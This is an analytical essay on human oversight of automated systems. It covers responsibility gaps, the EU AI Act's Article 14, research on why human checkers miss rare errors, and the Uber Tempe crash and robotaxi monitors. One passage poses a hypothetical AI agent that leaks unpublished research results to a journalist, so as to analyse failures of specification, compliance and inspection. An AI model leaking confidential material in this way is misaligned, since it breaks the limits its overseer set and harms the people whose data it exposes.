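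MCAS did not learn, and engineers could predict how it would respond to a false reading. The MAX crashes better fit what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. After the 2018 Uber crash, for instance, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

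One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The NTSB compares the MAX crashes to it because French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not allow the crew to quickly diagnose blocked speed sensors. After the MAX crashes, too, some critics questioned the pilots' abilities. The House committee answered that both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

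The idea of a crumple zone does not excuse every operator. The captain who landed safely the day before the Lion Air crash reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that he had needed the cutout switches. He knew this and could have written it down, and the House committee thinks the information could have helped the next crew. He had far more control over that omission than the next crew had over MCAS.

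Some philosophers deny that Matthias's gap exists. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that responsibility takes several forms and that people can still hold somebody responsible when one form does not apply. A simpler reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine knows it is unpredictable, and so has chosen to take the risk. Matthias could answer that taking a risk with reasonable care does not make someone blameworthy for every result.

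Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, rely on answerability instead of blame. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, and if she only looked for patterns afterwards, she would find some harms too late. Baum and colleagues propose that she oversee the agent mainly in advance, by writing down the rules, values and limits it must work within and when it must ask her. After each round of work, she would inspect the records and revise the rules.

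Baum and colleagues hold an overseer strictly answerable for what her agent does because she had the chance to take precautions. She owes an explanation even if she was not at fault. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which helps to establish who should explain what. Suppose the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist. She may have forgotten to write a confidentiality rule (specification), the software may have turned her rule into the wrong restriction (translation), the agent may have broken a clear rule (compliance), or she may have overlooked an earlier leak in the records (inspection).

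This closes the gap in one sense of responsibility, because someone always has to answer for the leak, but it does not guarantee that anyone will catch the email before it goes out. If she wrote no rule that would stop the email or refer it to her, no one is responsible for catching the leak while the agent is working, and inspection can only help with the next one. The account also depends on her having a real opportunity to take precautions. An employee has no such opportunity if she has to use an agent whose rules she cannot change and whose records she cannot read, and holding her strictly answerable would make her a crumple zone.

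### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is largely about overseers' ability. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues show that most of the five correspond to their own conditions.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports | What it specifies about errors |
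|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | Mentions anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, without listing any |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control | Concerns a bias in the overseer |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Nothing |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | Nothing; applies in any situation |
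| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power and self-control | Nothing |

An overseer could have all five abilities without knowing which errors to look for. The article aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which identifies only broad kinds of harm. It comes closest to naming an error class in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which in effect makes them responsible for catching false matches. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) points out that the draft Act did not explain why two overseers are better than one for this kind of system in particular.

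Placing a person in the process is not enough. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites draft European Commission guidelines under which a system stays in the high-risk category if the person involved cannot actually overturn its output. He also notes that a regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person can override a wrong output when it matters.

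These duties do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including many in employment, credit scoring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the first date by 16 months. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, but Sterz and colleagues warn that the article gives the standards bodies too little guidance on what effective oversight is. Companies therefore have time to draw up their own lists of error classes, but the article gives them little help in doing so.

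### Should the law rely on overseers at all?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of a human check is reassuring and the front-line operator can be blamed when the check fails. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it.

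Laux agrees that the solution is to design better institutions, but is less certain that overseers must fail. He notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on people's biases towards algorithms and that nobody can currently give a general estimate of how reliable overseers are. He proposes designing institutions on the expectation that overseers will sometimes fail, as democracies do with officials, and calls this institutionalised distrust. For example, several overseers could decide a case together, just as a jury has twelve members partly because one of them might be corrupt. Companies could also rotate their outside auditors to stop them from growing too friendly with the company, although Laux admits that a new auditor may know less about the system.

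Such measures help when overseers can catch an error but may be careless, biased or under pressure. They help much less when nobody can catch it, as when several dispatchers all read the same queue. Green's demand for evidence addresses this problem more directly, particularly if an organisation has to meet it for each error class. Before relying on a dispatcher to catch gas leaks that have been rated too low, the association would have to show that such leaks reach her and that she recognises them.

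Laux supports asking for this kind of evidence but warns that it can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is. Everyone can agree that a plumber went to the wrong flat, but before the association can test whether someone catches unfair waiting times, it has to decide how large a difference between groups of tenants counts as an error.

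## What people can be expected to catch

Once the association has decided what counts as an error, it needs to estimate how many a dispatcher will catch. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by asking people to search luggage X-rays, medical scans or letters on a screen. Hardly any of their experiments resemble a queue of repair requests, so the results are more useful for understanding how checking fails than for predicting one dispatcher's catch rate.

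### Why rare errors raise the threshold

An overseer with a given sensitivity, d′, can still set her criterion, c (her threshold for raising the alarm), high or low. The best setting depends on how common errors are. In the standard version of signal detection theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for errors and for sound cases. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then:

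$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}\right)$$

Here *p* is the base rate, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If half of all cases contain an error and the two costs are equal, the best threshold is zero. As errors become rarer, (1 − *p*)/*p* grows and the threshold rises. An overseer who objects less readily as the software improves, or a person who clicks through an AI agent's approval prompts, may therefore be responding sensibly.

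Suppose a dispatcher reads all 10,000 requests that the software ranks as routine in a year, and 40 of them are really gas leaks. That is 0.4 per cent, close to the rate in North American breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. If her d′ is 2, the threshold makes a great difference to what she catches:

| Threshold | c | Leaks caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
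|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 34 | 1,580 | 1 in 48 |
| Best if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 0.46 | 28 | 724 | 1 in 27 |
| Stricter | 1 | 20 | 227 | 1 in 12 |
| Best if both mistakes cost the same | 2.76 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 3 |

The last threshold produces the fewest mistakes, about 39, but 38 of them are missed gas leaks. An association that judged her by the percentage of her decisions that were right would push her towards this threshold. To get a better result, someone has to decide how many wasted call-outs are acceptable to catch one leak, and tell her. But no threshold lets her catch most of the leaks and also be right most of the time when she raises the alarm. She would need greater skill or a higher base rate of leaks to do both.

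### Experiments with rare targets

People raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial luggage images for targets. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

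*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search for rare targets with one in which about half the images contained a target. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity barely changed. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests that some weak results were not published. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

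The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the habit of saying so. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes shift the other way and begin to count milder examples as clear ones become rare. Few overseers learn immediately whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how many rare errors overseers miss. A dispatcher who hears nothing about her decisions might start flagging trivial problems.

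But misses are also common in real clinics. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed fewer.

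An overseer with several kinds of error to find may also miss the rarest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. When an item was one that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, players found it in 92 per cent of cases. They found the 30 rarest items, which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, in only 27 per cent of cases. Frequent errors of one kind therefore do not keep an overseer alert to another, and a dispatcher who corrects wrong addresses all day may still overlook a gas leak.

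The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms.

### Lapses of attention

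Overseers with a raised threshold miss a case because they look at it and judge it harmless, but sometimes overseers miss one because they are thinking about something else. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

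Such experiments use brief signals that disappear if nobody notices them. Someone watching a moving vehicle faces much the same task. A dispatcher can reread a request, but she can still lose concentration. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some participants and 50 per cent for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task.

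People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the targets were often did not improve their predictions of who would miss one. They still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because 20 years of earlier research supports this. They also suspect that their questions kept people more attentive than usual, in which case mind wandering would matter more in ordinary work.

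Raised thresholds and wandering minds need different remedies. If a dispatcher's threshold is too high, the association can tell her that it would accept 700 false alarms to catch 28 leaks. If she has stopped reading properly, that will hardly help, and she probably needs shorter spells at the queue or more varied work. Her catch rate alone would not show which problem she has, but her false alarms give a clue. A higher threshold reduces them, while mind-wandering made them more common in this experiment.

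### Checking a machine that is usually right

An overseer who checks an AI system's work also sees its answer, which can expose them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

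*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The rarity of wrong suggestions cannot explain these drops, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to hospitals because the AI product was simulated.

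Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. This figure is a share of errors, so it does not show how often clinicians followed bad advice or whether the AI did more harm than good. A warning may not be enough to prevent this bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

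Ignoring an AI system's advice would often be worse than following it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right for 90 per cent of patients and doctors who are right for 80 per cent. If the diagnosis is yes or no and their mistakes are independent, a doctor and the tool will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients. The tool will be right in 18 of these cases and the doctor in eight. A doctor who always overrides the tool therefore lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. To improve on the tool, she must separate the eight cases from the 18, and she cannot do that from the disagreement alone. She and the tool will also agree on a wrong answer for two patients, and their agreement gives her no reason to look again.

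People may spend time checking and still notice less. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot appeared to have already marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first 240 pictures but left out five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students checking the robot's marks found 3.3.

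Both groups uncovered nearly all of every board, took their time and said they had worked hard. The researchers conclude that students with the robot probably paid less attention to what they were looking at. This makes diligence hard to audit. A log can show that a dispatcher opened every request and kept it on screen for a minute, but not whether she would have noticed an error. To test that, the association would have to give her requests with known errors and count how many of the errors she finds.

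### Would a shorter list help?

These results seem to support giving each overseer less to look for. The argument has three premises: attention is limited, people find what they are looking for more often than what they are not, and a shorter list leaves more attention for each item. If all three are true, an overseer with less to look for should catch more.

One study provides the best evidence both for the second premise and against the conclusion. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Eighty-three per cent of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on another task.

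*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists looking for one kind of abnormality would miss others that they should report. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Of these radiologists, 66 per cent missed the mass and 30 per cent missed swollen lymph nodes on the same scan. The researchers then gave the scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of five abnormalities to look for, including the mass and the swollen lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the lymph nodes.

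So people are much better at finding what someone has told them to look for, as the second premise holds. But the first group had a narrow remit, and most of them missed a large cancer. The third premise looks weaker too, since nearly everyone could manage a list of five. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the second group saw only two scans and did not have to mark every nodule, so they may have had more attention to spare. A much longer list could still lead people to miss things. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others.

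Experience does little to help people notice what they aren't looking for. In Williams and colleagues' study, neither years of practice nor a specialism in chest imaging predicted who would see the mass. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies and found that 62 per cent of novices and 56 per cent of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Robson and Tangen regard this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to filter out what does not matter to their task. An overseer needs the same skill, but it becomes dangerous when she filters out an error that nobody else is looking for.

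Whether a narrow remit is worth this risk depends on which errors the organisation leaves out. Suppose shortening the list raises the catch rate for the remaining errors by ten percentage points, while the rate for a dropped class falls from 97 to 34 per cent, as it did for the breast mass. If all the errors are equally serious, the shorter list catches more only when the remaining errors are over six times as common as the dropped ones. If a colleague or an automated check already catches the dropped class, little is lost. A narrow remit therefore makes most sense when the organisation has assigned the other classes to another person or check.

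These experiments also don't show that a duty to catch everything would work better. The radiologists who found the mass had a list that named it, and Williams and colleagues did not test an instruction to report anything unusual. People with a vague duty to check everything might look for whatever they happen to have in mind, which for most of the first group evidently did not include breast cancer.

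### Does a second checker help?

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding another person. This helps most if the two people's misses are independent, as in the model of residual errors. But people may make less effort when they know a colleague will also check, an effect psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews an experiment in which people monitored an automated chemical plant in pairs. Each person checked so much less that the pair together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone. In two aviation studies, pairs also detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

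Pairs in those studies worked at the same time, but Cymek tested people who worked one after the other, as many dispatchers and radiologists do. In each of two experiments, about 20 people working alone and 40 working in teams of two searched simulated medical images for rare targets. In the first experiment, the second person could not see what the first had marked. Neither person tried less hard than people working alone, and the teams found more targets, though they also raised more false alarms.

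In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first inspector's marks and spent significantly less time searching. The teams still found more targets than people working alone. Second inspectors found as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, so they may not have needed some of the time they saved. However, the marks could have helped them find those targets, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well without them.

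The first checker's reliability also matters. In another experiment that Cymek describes, people proofread a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if that reader had been less reliable. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot were in a similar position, since the robot had been right 72 times in a row before its first miss. People may therefore check an AI system's work less well when the system is reliable.

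Some hospital studies found that a second radiologist detected slightly more breast cancers, others found no difference, and in one the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. The laboratory results support hiding the first checker's conclusions from the second if the association mainly wants to catch more errors and can investigate more false alarms. Showing those conclusions makes more sense if the second checker's job is to stop unnecessary call-outs.

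### Errors that suit a person

An error can meet Gaube and colleagues' conditions for detection and still be one that a person is poorly placed to catch. A person is most useful when she has evidence that the software lacks. A dispatcher who knows that a block of flats has two entrances can see why a plumber will go to the wrong one. If she has only the request that the software has already processed, she may do little more than approve its answer. Asking her to rank a request before she sees the software's ranking would at least give the association a second opinion.

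The error also has to be common enough in the cases she reads. The luggage game suggests that a rate below about 1 per cent is risky, although a phone game is a poor basis for a fixed limit. Airports raise the rate by projecting fake threats into X-ray images, which also lets them measure how often screeners catch threats. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting fake cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

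It helps if the association can name the error. A dispatcher told to "check that the address matches the tenant's flat" knows what to look for, unlike one told only to "review the booking". False alarms should also take little time or money, so that she can act on a slight suspicion. Ringing a tenant to confirm an address takes a minute, so she can do it whenever she has a doubt. She will hesitate to send an emergency engineer, because that is much more expensive.

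Software is better than people at catching some errors, even ones a person could recognise. The association's system can compare every outgoing message with the tenant's record and block any phone number that belongs to someone else. A dispatcher would have to read thousands of messages to find the few that leaked a number, which is the kind of search people do worst.

Gas leaks are harder, because they are rare and serious and tenants describe them in many different ways. The association could use software to raise the base rate. Suppose a filter picks out every routine request that mentions a smell, a headache or a boiler, and that this gives 400 of the 10,000 requests, including 36 of the 40 leaks. With the same skill and a neutral threshold, the dispatcher would catch about 30 leaks and raise 58 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three would be right. Without the filter, she could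 catch 34 leaks by using a low threshold, but she would raise 1,580 false alarms and would probably have abandoned that threshold by the end of the year. Her skill might be lower on the filtered requests, since even the harmless ones would look a little like leaks. Someone else would also need to be responsible for the four leaks that the filter misses, because the dispatcher would never read those requests.

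## Responsible for everything: safety drivers in test vehicles

A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads makes the safety driver responsible for catching anything the car does wrong. It can't give the driver a list of likely errors, because the test is partly meant to discover them. A housing association can give its dispatchers such a list because it has seen most of the likely errors before.

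The best-documented example is a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published Uber's instructions to its drivers, the software's record of the seconds before the crash and an analysis of where the driver was looking. These documents show how a single driver became the last check on an error that Uber had foreseen.

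### What Uber told its drivers to do

Uber's drivers had to watch everything the car did and be ready to take control for any reason. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* gives examples, such as the car running a red light or straying into another lane, but the duty extended to "any unsafe maneuver". The drivers then had to steer, brake or do whatever else would prevent an accident. They had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake so they could react faster. They also had to record errors and near misses on a tablet, write reports for the engineers and act as ambassadors for the technology.

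She also had to enforce some limits on the tests. According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software would start only on a route that Uber had mapped. Uber had also ruled out testing in heavy rain or snow, but it left drivers to enforce that rule.

Training lasted at least three weeks. On a closed course, trainees practised with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on real test runs. Uber therefore knew that jaywalkers were a hazard and trained its drivers to look out for them, but it did not design its software to expect people to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

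### Where the second person's tasks went

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a driver and a second person, who sat in the front passenger seat and took notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The driver in the Tempe crash began her training as a note-taker and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

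| What the second person did | What happened to it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Recorded unusual events on a laptop | The driver did it on the tablet, with one or two touches while the car was moving |
| Watched for abnormal driving by the car | The driver, who already had this duty, did it alone |
| Helped with navigation | The tablet showed the driver the route |
| Called out road signs | The driver had to read them unprompted |
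| Talked to the operations centre | The driver reported takeovers to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route |
| Could see whether the driver was watching the road | Nobody in the car could; supervisors had camera footage but rarely reviewed it |

The driver had taken over every task in the second person's job description, but she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The last item in the table was not in the job description. The NTSB considers the second person both an extra chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her duties.

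Uber encouraged its drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, which is much harder when no colleague is in the car. It also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors usually checked the footage only after someone had reported a problem. These checks found 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

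Even a safety driver who is responsible for everything cannot sensibly be responsible for catching her own inattention, because a driver who has stopped watching is unlikely to notice that she has stopped. Someone or something else has to be responsible for catching it. The second person in the vehicle had done this informally, and Uber did not give the job to anyone else.

### How the car left emergencies to the driver

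The Volvo came with a factory system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent commands.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the hazard remained and the software could avoid a crash within its limits, it then braked. If it couldn't avoid a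 crash, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The worry was reasonable, because Uber's cars had already had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But the delay made the driver much more important. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes her as the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies, so she had to recognise a real hazard while the software was still assessing it.

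The software did not tell her when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it alerted her as it held back the brakes, but the NTSB's final report is explicit that there was no alert at that point. Its timeline gives the full sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
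| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between classifying her as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |

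Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would probably travel along their lane. So although it tracked her for more than five seconds, it did not detect that she was walking across the road until she was directly in the car's path. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

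Volvo later simulated what its factory system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The check that Uber had switched off would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

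### The driver's failure and Uber's

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

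The evidence against the driver is strong. Her phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up only one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show that she had not.

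An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers mostly watch their own lane, so even a careful driver might not have seen her. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and by then she was in the next lane, in clear view. A driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. In a police test, an officer in the driver's seat saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But he was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so the test is weak evidence of what a driver at 44 miles per hour would have noticed.

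This suggests that the driver was responsible for catching this kind of error and failed to. She had the training, the view and the controls she needed, and a competent, attentive person would probably have caught it. But the NTSB also calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to watch a system less closely because it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times. Research on vigilance makes it a serious possibility that most people would stop paying attention after months of this work. If so, it is unrealistic to judge the arrangement by what an attentive driver could have done.

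One can still blame both the driver and Uber, because they made different decisions. The driver chose to stream a programme although she knew Uber prohibited phone use. Uber chose how much the car's safety would depend on her watching the road. Her misconduct does not excuse Uber, which had already caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and so had good reason to expect others would.

The driver deliberately turned on a television programme, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to blame her for a failure her employer made predictable. That objection, which is the worry behind the idea of a moral crumple zone, would be persuasive if her mind had simply wandered. Still, blaming her does little to prevent the next crash, since an equally bored replacement would have had the same car and the same lack of supervision. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and it addressed all six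 of its recommendations to organisations.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a maximum speed of 25 miles per hour. It again put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the other took notes and acted as a second monitor.

The factory braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber fixed the radar problem by changing the frequency of its radars, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority. It also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk, and it kept a record of an object's earlier movements when the object's classification changed.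 In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But Uber was testing at up to 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe, so the result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

Before the crash, Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break at least every four and a half hours. After the crash, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a mandatory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This made the supervisor responsible for catching the driver's inattention and gave them a reason to look at footage before anyone had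 complained. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the camera system "begin" to address the problem. That wording seems fair, because the agency had no measurements of how much more often the new crews noticed hazards.

### Test drivers and safety monitors today

Test drivers are still normally responsible for catching every kind of failure. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's rules for test vehicles, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who is "expected to monitor the driving environment" and supervise both the vehicle and its driving system. The driver must be capable of taking physical control at any time. This definition covers every failure without listing specific ones. The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. It may include a list of likely hazards and a description of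 how the company tests for both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. A company can therefore know a good deal about which errors to expect even though the definition of the driver's job mentions none of them.

The Tempe crash strongly influenced Pennsylvania's guidance. From July 2018, the state asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to put two people in the car or give a single driver enhanced training. Permits were voluntary at the time, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in the state had applied for one, and all six used two people.

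Some robotaxi services have used a safety monitor who does not sit behind the wheel. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat. A monitor there may be responsible for catching everything a safety driver is, but is less able to act. The monitor can watch for almost everything a safety driver would and may be able to stop the car, but has no pedals and cannot easily steer round a cyclist. The monitor would not meet California's definition of a test driver, which requires someone in the driver's seat.

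Tesla has since removed many of its monitors. By August 2026 its Austin fleet appeared to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By early September the total had reportedly passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

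A simple calculation shows what such totals can establish. If a certain kind of failure happens on average once every *m* miles, the chance of driving *n* miles without meeting it is roughly:

$$e^{-n/m}$$

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about three times *m*. So if Tesla's cars really had no notable incidents in 380,000 miles, the true rate is probably below one in every 127,000 miles, provided conditions stay the same. This limit is useful, but it leaves room for rare and serious failures and depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

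The same calculation applies when a company removes the safety driver. California requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their vehicles. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). A light vehicle could complete 50,000 miles without a particular failure even if that failure occurs about once every 17,000 miles. The miles also count as evidence only if the safety driver notices and records what goes wrong, so an inattentive driver can make the software look better than it is.

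### What a catch-all remit achieves and what it hides

One of Uber's earlier incidents shows the advantage of making safety drivers responsible for everything. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the driver took control and steered away. The test car hit a parked car, but the driver avoided a head-on collision without first having to decide whether the situation was their responsibility. Drivers often can't see the cause of a failure from their seat, so a narrower remit could make them hesitate when they have only a second or two to act.

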